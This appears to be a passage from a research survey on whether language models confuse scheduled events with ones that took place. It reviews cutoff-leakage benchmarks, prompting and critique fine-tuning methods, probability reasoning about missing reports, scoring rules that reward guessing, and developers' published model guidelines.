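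In the second stage, the model predicted the dates of events after its knowledge cutoff. It trained on 7,000 real articles from January to July 2024 and a smaller number of invented ones for August 2024 to February 2025. The test used real news from those later months. Liu and colleagues report that the model predicted dates better than DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times larger. In the third stage, the model wrote headlines for future months without further training.

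Being able to date events helps a model check whether a planned date has passed. But the prediction task assumes that the event occurs. The model receives a headline and a summary and has to say when the event takes place. It has to give a date even if the organisers have cancelled the event. The training might therefore encourage the model to treat events that never happened as if they did, and a test made up only of news events that happened wouldn't reveal this.

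To cover event status, the task would need to include postponed and cancelled events and to reward the model for answering that an event did not take place or that its outcome is unknown. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* comes closer because its training critiques explicitly separate scheduled events from completed ones.

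## Prompting and fine-tuning a model to respect a date

Suppose someone asks a current model to describe the Tokyo Games as of 1 January 2020. The model's training text covers the postponement, the new date and the ceremony in 2021. A correct answer leaves these out and says the Games are due to open on 24 July 2020. Researchers call this ex-ante reasoning, which means answering only with what people could have known by a given date. They mostly want it for backtesting, in which a model "forecasts" past events so that they can score its skill immediately.

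To respect a date, a model has to distinguish "was scheduled" from "took place" even when it has learned the outcome, and describe the event only as planned. In a typical false occurrence, by contrast, the model has evidence of a plan and supplies the outcome. A model could get better at withholding outcomes it has learned without getting better at recognizing when it has no information about an outcome, so all the evidence in this section is indirect.

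### Telling a model that its memory ends earlier

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether a prompt is enough. One of their two prompts said that the model's memory ended on 31 December of a certain year and that it must assume it had never learned anything later. They tried both prompts on three sets of questions:

- 675 factual questions about things that changed, such as who is president of the United States.
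- 303 questions about word meanings, such as what "TikTok" meant before the app existed.
- 689 questions whose answer depends on a later event that the question doesn't mention. With a cutoff of 2018, for example, the Tokyo Olympics should be in 2020, because nobody had heard of COVID-19.

Averaged across DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, the success rates were 82.5%, 70.0% and 19.2%, the last of these on causally linked questions. Two reasoning models did better on those questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70 to 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48 to 53%.

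The 70% success rate for word meanings is less impressive than it looks, because an answer counts as a success if the prompt moves it at all towards the old meaning, relative to the new one. If the prompt only changed the wording at random, about half the answers would pass.

The causally linked questions come closest to testing event status. One asks when Euro 2020 "would" be scheduled for, but others are badly worded for this purpose. With a cutoff of 2010, one asks which country "hosted" the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. The benchmark's expected answer is Morocco, the original host, but the tournament was held in Equatorial Guinea, so the answer, read literally, reports an event that never happened. None of the four options lets a model answer that the tournament hasn't taken place yet.

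### Recalling the cutoff before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, kept the same prompt and added one or two short steps before the answer. In self-recall, the model states its cutoff in one sentence. In question-recall, it writes one sentence about relevant events and their years, or states that it knows of none before the cutoff. The table gives success rates on the causally linked questions, counting only answers that were right for the cutoff date.

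| Model | Cutoff prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With self-recall, then question-recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The recall steps also raised the factual scores of Llama and GPT-4o by 10 to 12 points, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2. Scores on word meanings rose by 0.3 to 4.3 points.

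Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning at length brings up facts from after the cutoff, which then determine the answer. This is a reason not to add "think step by step" to every prompt about dates, though it may not apply to models trained to reason.

These results can be fairly compared within a row of the table, but not with the earlier 19%, so they don't show that recall more than tripled success. With the same cutoff prompt and nearly the same scoring rule, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of the causally linked questions for Gao and colleagues and on 56.7% for Asai and colleagues. Asai and colleagues dropped every question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff. They also offered four options, while the earlier paper describes two.

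A second test in the same study uses the question "Has a historical event called {event} ever occurred?" It covers 900 events since 1201, mostly wars and battles, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each. The two recall steps raised Llama's average from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer is "no" every time, so a program that always answered "no" would score 100%. Repeating the questions with cutoffs after the events would show whether the recall steps also make a model answer "no" about events that happened before the cutoff.

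### Wording and position of the date

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark that later work on training uses. Its question-answering task asks for the exact date of an unexpected event, such as the grounding of the Costa Concordia, with the prompt's cutoff set a week, a month or a year before the event. A correct answer counts as a leak. Liu and colleagues first check that the model can give the date without a cutoff, because it can't leak a date it never learned. In another task, the model writes five facts about a Wikipedia topic as of a cutoff. The other two tasks cover share prices and computer science papers.

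With a cutoff one week before the event, GPT-4o gave the event's date 67.3% of the time. When the prompt added that the model was "not supposed to use any information after this date", the rate fell to 38.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 60.3% to 26.7%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's stayed at about 97%. On the Wikipedia task, no prompt made much difference to any of the three models. These models are old, but the results show that a prompt can work well for one model and do nothing for another.

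A model can also leak less because its answers have become useless. On share prices, the same kind of instruction reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6% to 7.2%, but the average gap between its answers and human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491. The drop in leakage was therefore partly due to wild answers.

Asking a model to check its own answer was the best prompt on most date questions, but it could fail on plans. With a cutoff at the end of 2011, one model stated that Facebook went public in May 2012. When checking its answer, it flagged the error but replaced the claim with "Facebook's successful 2012 IPO raised $16 billion," which also describes an event after the cutoff. Liu and colleagues make a similar mistake themselves. With the same cutoff, they count a sentence about "Facebook's acquisition of Instagram" as valid because Facebook was already interested in Instagram.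 The purchase came in April 2012, so the sentence presents an interest as a completed deal.

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues varied the wording and position of the cutoff instruction on the date questions. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" consistently led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after. They conclude that a prompt steers a model toward a period but gives it no way to check each fact against the date.

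"Assume today is" sets the reference date, while "use only information available before" limits the evidence, so the paper isn't quite right to call the two wordings logically equivalent. A model may not infer the second from the first, as a person would. System prompts usually contain only the first kind of statement, which was also unreliable in the earlier experiments on verb tenses. A developer who needs both should state both before the question.

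### Training a model to judge what was knowable

Ding and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning on good answers can't teach a model to respect a cutoff date, because whether an answer is right depends on the date. For example, "Elon Musk acquired Twitter" is acceptable with a cutoff in 2023 but not in 2020.

Their alternative trains the model to criticise answers. Each training example contains a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer. A teacher model, GPT-5.4, writes a short critique explaining which parts of the answer people could have known by the cutoff, and ends with "Conclusion: right" or "Conclusion: wrong". The smaller model learns to produce the critique and the verdict. When somebody later asks it a question, it answers without writing a critique first.

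The teacher's instructions for the Wikipedia task contain the grading rule from the opening section. Under this rule, an answer may call an event "scheduled, planned, announced, selected, or expected", but it may not present a later event "as already having happened". These instructions come closer to teaching a model to separate planned events from completed ones than any of the training methods in the previous section.

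In one example, a model had to give five facts about the Tokyo Games as of 1 January 2020. The teacher accepted that the opening "was planned for July 24, 2020". It rejected the claim that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020", correctly explaining that one could only have said at the time that it was scheduled to begin then. The relay didn't begin that day, because the Games had been postponed two days earlier.

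The results below are for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), with GPT-5.4 for comparison. Leakage is given as a share of answers on the date questions and as a share of claims on the Wikipedia task.

| Method | Leakage, date questions | Leakage, Wikipedia claims | Accurate Wikipedia claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff in the prompt | 76.75% | 21.82% | 61.67% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 21.75% | 26.76% | 59.96% |
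| Checking its own answer | 29.50% | 22.01% | 62.81% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.50% | 20.79% | 62.18% |
| Critique fine-tuning | 0.75% | 14.04% | 66.24% |
| GPT-5.4, cutoff in the prompt | 22.25% | 13.28% | 81.37% |

The paper's headline result is an average reduction in leakage of 41.89 percentage points, the mean of a 76.00-point fall on the date questions and a 7.78-point fall on the Wikipedia task. Leakage almost disappeared on the date questions, but nearly two thirds of it remained on the Wikipedia task. The Wikipedia result is more relevant for event status because the rule about planned events applies to that task.

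Ordinary fine-tuning did worse on the date questions than two of the prompts, which is odd. If every target answer had been "I don't know", the model should have learned to give that answer. But GPT-5.4 wrote the targets, and it leaks on 22% of these questions, so some targets may contain leaked dates. GPT-5.4 was given the true date of the event when it wrote critiques, so part of the advantage of critique training may come from that extra information.

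The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also improved with critique training, from 69.80% to 5.80% on the date questions and from 23.34% to 11.76% on Wikipedia claims. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 20.75% and 16.32%, but the date-question figure seems to come from a different test set. With a cutoff one day before the event, the untrained model's 81.44% and the critique-trained model's 5.99% correspond to 136 and 10 answers out of 167. Ordinary fine-tuning's 20.80% corresponds to 26 out of 125, but to no whole number out of 167. Ding and colleagues state that all models had the same test sets, and they give no error bars.

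They also removed parts of the critique to see which mattered, using the 7-billion-parameter model. Without the final verdict, leakage rose from 0.75% to 4.25% on the date questions and from 14.04% to 14.80% on Wikipedia claims. When they replaced the Wikipedia critiques with critiques that checked only whether claims were true, leakage rose to 22.01% and accuracy fell to 61.78%, about the same as with no training. So training on criticism in general didn't help on the Wikipedia task, where the model needed explanations of what people could have known at the cutoff. They didn't run a matching test of the explanations on the date questions.

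### Whether a match with the outcome is a leak

An answer to a date question counts as a leak if the event came after the cutoff and the answer gives its true date. This applies however the model arrived at the date, so a correct date reached by sound forecasting also counts.

One training question asks when rescuers freed twelve boys and their football coach from a flooded cave in Thailand. The answer is 10 July 2018. With a cutoff of 10 June, nobody could have known this, since the boys weren't yet trapped. But Ding and colleagues also set cutoffs one day before each event. By the end of 9 July, divers had brought out eight of the boys, so "probably tomorrow" would have been a sensible forecast, but the rule treats it as knowledge from after the cutoff.

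ExAnte deals with this by leaving out predictable events. GPT-4o picked events that were hard to foresee, and two people removed any that were still predictable. This makes lucky or skilful guesses rare, but it also removes scheduled events, where a model has to choose between "is due to" and "did". If scheduled events stayed in the set, the rule would count correct answers about them as leaks. For example, if a model was asked on 1 June when a museum would open and answered "12 June", it would be marked as leaking even though that date had already been announced.

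For share prices, a forecast within 3% of the real price counts as a leak. Liu and colleagues concede that this may occasionally catch a good forecast. But when they counted only forecasts within 0.1% of a price a year ahead, the leakage rate was still 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43% for GPT-4o. Nobody forecasts share prices that well, so most of those matches must come from memory.

Refusals are a bigger problem. Both papers count an answer as valid only if it doesn't leak and is good enough, so a model can't score well by refusing. Neither applies this check to the date questions, where abstaining is the only right answer. The teacher's instructions also mark any specific future date as wrong. In the data that Ding and colleagues describe, every cutoff comes before the event, so a model that had learned only to answer "I don't know" to questions of this form would have 0% leakage. We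 therefore can't tell from the 0.75% leakage rate, which fits 3 answers out of 400, whether the model checks dates or has stopped answering.

The missing control is easy to add. Half the questions should have a cutoff after the event, so that the model has to give the date. The teacher's instructions already include a rule for that case.

The Wikipedia task has a better safeguard because it measures accuracy as well as leakage, and critique training improved both. Some of the improvement may come from the model choosing safer facts. When asked about Emma Watson as of 2011, the untrained model mentioned a United Nations role from 2014. The trained model avoided this, but two of its five facts were that she was 20 years old and that she was a British actress.

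The leakage rule for this task has a different gap. A claim has leaked if the topic's Wikipedia page at the cutoff doesn't support it but the latest page does. Applied to the Tokyo Games as of 1 January 2020, the rule gives these results:

| Claim | Supported at the cutoff | Supported by the latest page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Games are due to open on 24 July 2020" | Yes | Only as the original plan | Accurate |
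| "The Games opened on 23 July 2021" | No | Yes | Leaked |
| "The Games opened on 24 July 2020" | No | No | Inaccurate, but not leaked |

The last claim is the clearest false occurrence of the three, but it doesn't raise the leakage rate because a plan reported as an outcome counts as leakage only if the plan later succeeded. Using this benchmark to evaluate event status therefore requires counting such claims separately.

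### Looking at the reasons as well as the answer

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, examine the reasons a model gives for a forecast. They split the explanation into single claims and find the earliest date each was public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate each claim's weight, meaning how much it moves the forecast. The leakage score is the share of the total weight that comes from leaked claims, those first public after the cutoff. A correct forecast based on old evidence scores zero, a result the date-matching rule can't give. A schedule published before the cutoff also counts as acceptable evidence.

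In one case, a model had to forecast as of 1 September 2018 whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about Tesla. It cited a settlement with the regulator and dated it to late August, before the cutoff, but the settlement actually came on 29 September. Leaked information accounted for 46% of the weight behind its forecast.

To check for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues used 827 questions whose outcomes came after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Without web search, the scores were 0.2 to 0.6%, compared with 1.0 to 5.2% on 1,942 older questions. The measure rarely flags honest forecasts, but it covers only the reasons a model writes down.

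Telling a model to ignore later information only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. Some outcomes came before all the models' knowledge cutoffs and some came after. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups. When the models also reasoned step by step, over 98% of their explanations contained no later information, yet they still did better on the outcomes they could have learned. The difference in Brier score was 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for reasoning models. It was only 0.011 for human forecasters, so the two groups of questions were about equally hard.

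Reasoning models did best on Gao and colleagues' causally linked questions and worst here. The two results are compatible because a reasoning model may be good at working out which answer suits the cutoff, while what it remembers still influences its confidence.

Economists have developed two other checks that would suit event status. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) changes the date in the prompt and compares the forecasts. If a model ignores everything after the cutoff, changing the prompt's date from one later date to another shouldn't affect its forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model only a company's name and a date and asks what it recalls. The model will commit to an answer if it has memorised the outcome and should abstain otherwise. A tester could do the same with a museum's name and planned opening date before showing the model any articles.

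### From past cutoffs to questions about today

Critique training carried over to new wordings. When Ding and colleagues trained the model on one wording or position of the cutoff and tested it on the other, leakage was 1.00 to 4.48% on the date questions. It was 16.13 to 19.01% on Wikipedia claims, so in the worst case the model kept only about a third of its improvement.

All of these tests state a cutoff in the past. Nobody has tested whether the trained model also handles ordinary questions better, such as whether a museum has opened, when the prompt contains today's date and an old announcement. There is some reason to expect that it would, because the same rule about planned and completed events applies, and the model has seen many examples of "began" corrected to "was scheduled to begin".

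There are also reasons for doubt. To reject a claim about 2014 in an answer for 2011, a model has to have learned when the event happened. It can't have learned this for an event after its knowledge cutoff, so it must rely on the documents. The date questions also reward abstaining every time, which could lead a model to answer "I don't know" about events that did take place. The SYNAPSE experiments showed how far training can shift a model's abstention rate.

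A developer could adapt the method by replacing the cutoff with evidence. Each training example would contain a reference date, one or more dated articles and a candidate answer, and the critique would explain whether the articles support the answer's event status. In half of the examples, the articles should report that the event took place, so that "was due to open" is the wrong answer. The developer could use the museum items from the section on testing to measure false and missed occurrences before and after the training, with no cutoff instruction in the prompt.

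## Answering when the outcome is unknown

Even a thorough search sometimes finds nothing from after the planned date. Suppose somebody asks on 20 June whether the museum has opened, and the search finds only the March announcement of a 12 June opening. If most museums open on the day they announce, the answer "yes" is probably true, but it is still a false occurrence.

### Why a correct guess can mislead

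Someone who hears "the museum opened on 12 June" will assume that the speaker has evidence of the opening, such as a news report or a visit. If the speaker has read only the March announcement, that assumption is wrong even if the museum opened on time. This matters most when the listener has also read the announcement and wants to confirm it, because they will believe that two sources agree when there is only one.

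Philosophers often discuss a similar case, in which a lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, yet most people would object if a friend who hadn't seen the draw told them "your ticket lost". The friend is almost certainly right, but has spoken as if they knew the result.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, counts it as lying to deliberately withhold "information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". For someone about to buy a train ticket to the museum, the lack of any report that it opened is such information. A model that has mistaken a plan for a report isn't deliberately hiding anything, so its answer is arguably an error rather than a lie, but it misleads the user just as much.

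A reasonable opposing view is that an assertion can rest on any reliable grounds, whether a schedule or a report. People constantly state things based on a timetable, and conversation would be tiresome if they didn't. News reports are sometimes wrong too, and if a schedule is right more often than the average news report, it seems odd to accept the report and reject the schedule.

The example of a sunrise supports this view. If an almanac lists this morning's sunrise in Tokyo at about 4:25, a model can say plainly that the sun rose then. Listeners will assume that the time came from an almanac, so the answer doesn't mislead them about its basis. A sunrise also can't be postponed. Read literally, the definition of a false occurrence would cover this answer, because an almanac contains only predictions, but a sensible grader would make an exception for astronomy.

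The two views agree about a rocket launch. Weather and technical faults often delay launches, so an announced date is weak evidence that the rocket launched that day, and both views rule out saying "the rocket launched on Tuesday" if nobody has seen a report.

Suppose 98% of a league's matches take place on the scheduled day. Someone who has seen only the fixture list and says on Sunday that Saturday's match was played will be right 49 times out of 50. But the listener will probably ask the score next, and the speaker will have to admit to not knowing whether there was a match. The 98% is also an average over all the league's matches, and people are more likely to ask whether a match went ahead if it snowed that day, so the rate is probably lower for the matches they ask about.

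For the match, "they were due to play yesterday" is no longer than the plain assertion and doesn't mislead. "They will have played yesterday" also works, because it presents the match as an inference. Since the accurate wording is so easy to use, a reliable schedule is a poor reason to leave it out. Such wording is generally needed when the listener would expect the speaker to have seen a report, as with a match but not a sunrise.

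### What it means to find no report

The user may still want to know how likely it is that the event took place. Suppose 95% of events of a certain kind take place as scheduled, and a search finds a report of 90% of those that do. Of 1,000 such events, 950 take place, and the search finds reports of 855. It finds nothing for the other 145, of which 95 took place and 50 didn't. So if the search finds nothing, the chance that the event took place is 95 ÷ 145, or about 66%.

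Now suppose the search would also find a notice for 80% of the events that fell through, or 40 of the 50. That leaves 10 without a notice. If the search finds neither a report nor a notice, the chance that the event took place is 95 ÷ (95 + 10), or about 90%. A separate search for a change of plan is therefore useful even when it finds nothing.

The general formula is:

P(took place | nothing found) = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

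Here p is the share of events that take place as scheduled, r is the share of those events for which the search finds a report, and c is the share of the other events for which it finds a notice of cancellation. If r and c are equal, the chance that an event took place as scheduled is still p when the search finds nothing. The chance is lower than p only if reports of events are easier to find than notices of cancellation.

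The result depends heavily on r. The table keeps p at 95%.

| Search finds a report of | Chance it took place, if the search can't find cancellations | Chance it took place, if it finds 80% of cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of events that took place | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 66% | 90% |
| 99% | 16% | 49% |

A search might find reports of only half of the events that took place if it is run the same evening, but nearly all of them if it is run a month later. Finding no reports after a month is therefore much stronger evidence that an event didn't happen than finding none on the same night. The evidence is also stronger when the event is a cup final than when it is a village fair, because cup finals get more coverage.

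The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The 95% has to fit the event in question. If only 60% of launches went ahead on the announced day, the 66% would fall to 13% and the 90% to 43%. The share should also be lower if people mostly ask about doubtful events.
- A postponed event counts as one that didn't take place as scheduled. The result is therefore the chance that the event happened on the planned date, and a postponed event may have happened since.
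- The search never returns a false report, such as a preview that the model misreads as news of the opening.
- The search covers the period after the planned date. If the search engine's index ends on 10 June, it can't contain a report from 12 June, and finding nothing leaves the chance at 95%. A developer can check by searching for other events from the same week.

A developer can estimate r and c by running the search on past events with known outcomes. Without such a check, 66% and 90% are only illustrations, and a model shouldn't quote figures like these to a user.

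### Wording the answer

The right wording depends on what the evidence shows on the day of the question.

| Situation | Answer to "Has the museum opened?" |
|---|---|
| A report confirms the outcome | "Yes, it opened on 4 September, according to a news report from the next day." |
| The date has passed, but no outcome turned up | "It was due to open on 12 June. I found no report of the opening and no notice of a change, so it probably opened, but I can't confirm that." |
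| The date is still ahead | "Not yet. The museum announced in March that it would open on 12 June." |
| Sources conflict | "The museum said on 1 June that it had moved the opening to 4 September. A listings site says it opened on 12 June. The museum is more likely to be right." |

The second answer gives the plan, then what the search failed to find, then a judgement. A user who disagrees with the judgement can still use the rest. If nobody has searched for a change of plan, "may have opened" is safer than "probably opened". A model that can't search should give the date of its information instead, as in "As of May, it was due to open on 12 June. I don't know whether it did."

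When sources conflict, the model should name them and say which is more likely to be right, if there is a reason to prefer one. For example, if sources disagree about whether a museum has opened and one of them is the museum itself, answering only "The museum may or may not have opened" leaves out a useful fact.

Summaries and timelines have less room, but a few words are enough to show that an event was planned but not confirmed. A headline can read "Museum was due to open on 12 June", and a timeline entry can read "12 June: planned opening, outcome not found".

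Putting a warning on every answer would prevent false occurrences but make the model much less useful. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about events and 5 are wrong. If every answer ends with "this may be out of date", a user who wants to catch the errors has to check all 100. If the model hedges only on the 10 answers for which it found no outcome, and 4 of the errors are among them, the user can catch those 4 with 10 checks. Hedging about an event that a report confirms is also a missed occurrence.

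OpenAI has a good rule of thumb, which is to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". For example, someone planning a visit needs to know that nobody has confirmed the opening. OpenAI also wants its models to use ordinary words such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. This makes sense for scheduled events because a precise figure would suggest that somebody had measured p, r and c.

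### Why models guess, and how scoring can change that

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't score less than an abstention and sometimes scores more. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to get models that guess.

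Guessing is especially attractive for scheduled events because a guess that the event went ahead is usually right, whereas a guess at a stranger's birthday, an example from Kalai and colleagues, is almost always wrong. They also point out that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because this kind of grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

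They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so to get the highest score, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table applies this rule to the two cases where a search found nothing.

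| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for "it opened" at 66% | Expected score for "it opened" at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.45 | 0.05 |

The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. At a probability of 66%, the best response changes from "it opened" to "I don't know" once the threshold passes 0.66. At 90%, asserting the opening is still barely worthwhile with a threshold of 0.9. A tester could run the same items at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues suggest this check but leave open whether existing models would pass it.

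The rule solves only part of the problem, because it grades answers by what happened, regardless of the evidence behind them. Someone who knows only that 98% of matches go ahead would score 0.80 points on average by asserting that a match took place, even at a threshold of 0.9. The rule discourages guesses that are too uncertain, but it still rewards reporting a likely event as if it were known to have happened.

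OpenAI's ranking of answers in the *Model Spec* has the same weakness. It puts a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If a model guesses an outcome from a schedule and the guess turns out to be right, the ranking favors stating it confidently over admitting that it is based on a schedule. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule against misleading omissions.

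The museum items from the section on testing avoid this weakness, because their right answers depend on the evidence. Where the right answer is "unknown", the grader should give it the full point and deduct points for "it opened". The grader should also accept "probably, but I found no report". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are too crude for answers like this.

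### How well models judge events after their cutoff

A model that can't search and has to judge whether an event took place after its knowledge cutoff is in much the same position as a forecaster, because it has evidence from before the event and none from after. Forecasting studies are therefore fairly relevant, although their questions are about events still to come, and many of the questions, such as whether a share index will pass a certain level, don't involve anything planned.

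These studies often report expected calibration error. To calculate it, a tester groups forecasts by their stated probability, compares each group's average probability with the share that proved right, and averages the gaps. An error of 0.05 means the stated probabilities are off by about 5 percentage points on average.

Studies disagree about how well calibrated language models are when they forecast events. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which covers 1,367 events, strong models typically had a calibration error of 0.05 or less and weaker ones between 0.06 and 0.2. All of them were better calibrated than the prediction-market baseline. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduces KalshiBench, a set of prediction-market questions whose outcomes came after the models' training. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), Nel studied 300 questions from the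 prediction market Kalshi and found that leading models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate.

Doing worse than the base rate means forecasting less accurately than someone who gives every question the same probability, the overall share of "yes" outcomes. If 95% of scheduled events go ahead, a model that always answers "95%" is almost perfectly calibrated but can't tell which events will be cancelled. Calibration tests on scheduled events should therefore also check whether the model gives lower probabilities to the events that fell through.

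In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 questions from after the models' cutoffs. Some of their calibration figures can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 geopolitics questions correctly but got a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. If it had given each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, each right answer would have added at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, for an average of no more than 0.34.

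This probably happened because the prompt asked for a "confidence" without defining it. One published example pairs "NO" with 0.34, which makes sense only as the chance of "yes", while another pairs "NO" with 0.85 and calls it high confidence. A prompt that asks for a model's confidence should specify whether it means the probability that the event happened or the probability that the answer is correct.

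When Karkar and Chopra added up to ten news snippets from before each question's date, the four models' correct answers fell from 382 to 373 out of 600. The drop is too small to show that news hurts, but the news clearly didn't help much. In one failure, a model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June and correctly answered no. After reading headlines that called such a rise "likely", it changed its answer to yes. It gave too much weight to coverage of something that might happen, and the same mistake could lead a model to report a plan as an outcome.

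*Navigating Tomorrow* (Nako and Jatowt, 2025) is the nearest test of whether asking "how likely is it?" instead of "did it happen?" makes a model more careful. It compares "Will the following event happen?" with "Is it likely that the following event will occur?" on more than 5,000 event summaries, half of them real and half invented by a language model. Both questions called for a yes or no answer.

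For events dated after the cutoff, changing the wording changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in all six models. In five of them, a "yes" was right more often with the "likely" wording than with the other. Four models answered yes for fewer than 10% of the real events under either wording, so their tendency to answer no affected the results far more than the wording did. The best accuracy was 64%. Going by the published figures, always answering yes would have scored about 58%.

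The test used models that are now very old, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. It had no questions about whether a past event had happened and didn't require numerical answers, so it can't show whether asking "how likely" leads to better answers than asking "did it". A tester could put both questions about the museum to the same model in separate conversations, along with "How likely is it that the museum did not open?" The probabilities given for the museum opening and not opening should add up to 100%, but Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that models often fail checks of this kind.

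There is less evidence about abstention. The LLMLagBench results show that at least one model usually declines to answer about news it has never seen, but they don't cover scheduled events, where a model can guess the outcome from what was planned.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a system prompt dated 9 November 2026 for a model whose reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. Under this prompt, Claude "often can't know either way and says so" when events may have come after the cutoff, and it "neither confirms nor denies post-May 2026 claims it can't verify without search". A model that followed this rule would not have denied Nicolás Maduro's capture. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic adds that Claude "says it doesn't know rather than guessing" when it has no real basis for a fact.

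The Opus 5 prompt also covers one event from after the model's cutoff. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two newer models because of US export controls, then restored it on 1 July. The prompt includes a notice with these dates and an instruction to confirm the suspension if someone asks. It also explains that Claude knows of these events only from the notice and that things may have changed since. This gives the model both the outcome and the grounds for stating it, but a developer can write such notices by hand for only a few events.

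OpenAI's guidelines list a model's knowledge cutoff among the causes of uncertainty and suggest phrases such as "if my information is up to date". In one example, a model asked for Paraguay's current population should search and date its figure instead of presenting a 2022 census figure as current. The same reasoning applies to a model that presents an old plan as the current state of affairs.

These documents describe how the companies want a model to behave, and it may not always behave that way. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published texts are the version that some chats use when web search is off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Updates to the prompts also don't apply to developers who use Claude through its API, so they need to write their own instructions.

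Developers should add a rule about plans, which Anthropic's cutoff instructions don't cover. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from today. In May, that person would have said that a museum "is due to open on 12 June". In November, the same person should say that it "was due to open" and that they don't know whether it did. The prompt includes the current date, so the model has the information it needs to change the tense. But experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that the date alone may not be enough, so developers should state the rule explicitly and test it.
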